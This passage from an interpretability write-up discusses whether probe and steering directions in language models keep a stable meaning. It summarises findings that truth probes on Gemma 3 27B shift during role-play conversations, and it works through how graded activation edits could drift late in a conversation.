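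Of the six cases, the character counts come closest to this test, because the model has to combine the edited count with the length of the next word to decide whether to break the line. The toy model of beliefs is the furthest from it, because Emneby and colleagues edited its activations at the final normalisation step, immediately before the output, so the edits could not affect any substantial later computation.

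### Directions that change during a conversation

All these tests assume that a direction keeps its meaning from one prompt to the next. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found reason to doubt this. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions together with each possible answer, and fitted a probe to separate true answers from false ones. To evaluate the probe, they subtracted its score for the false answer to each question from its score for the true one and added up the differences. A negative total means the probe tends to score false answers higher than true ones.

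To make the probe more robust, the researchers included prompts in the fitting data that told the model to answer everything with the opposite of the truth. They then replayed conversations in which a model discusses its own consciousness, or describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. In both cases, the total stayed positive throughout for general questions but turned negative for questions about the conversation's topic.

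The model's answers also changed. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. The direction may therefore have kept the same meaning, such as "the answer that fits the current role", while the model's treatment of particular statements changed. Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation. When the model played both sides of an argument about consciousness, the representations switched with the speaker, and clearly fictional stories had much less effect.

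They also found that steering along a direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, though not in every conversation. That is harder to reconcile with the direction having a stable meaning. But they steered at different token positions from those they had used to study truth, so the result doesn't directly test the same representation.

These experiments used two classes, and a graded edit could go wrong after a much smaller change. Suppose that late in a conversation, a probe fitted to short prompts gives every birth year as 30 years too high. For someone born in 1900 it gives 1930, so an edit to 1950 moves the activation by only 20 years, to 1920. The direction still works, but every edit ends up 30 years below its target. An interchange would avoid the error if the source activation came from the same point in the same conversation, because both readings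 would be off by the same amount. Plotting obtained against requested values both early and late in a conversation would show whether an edit needs correcting.
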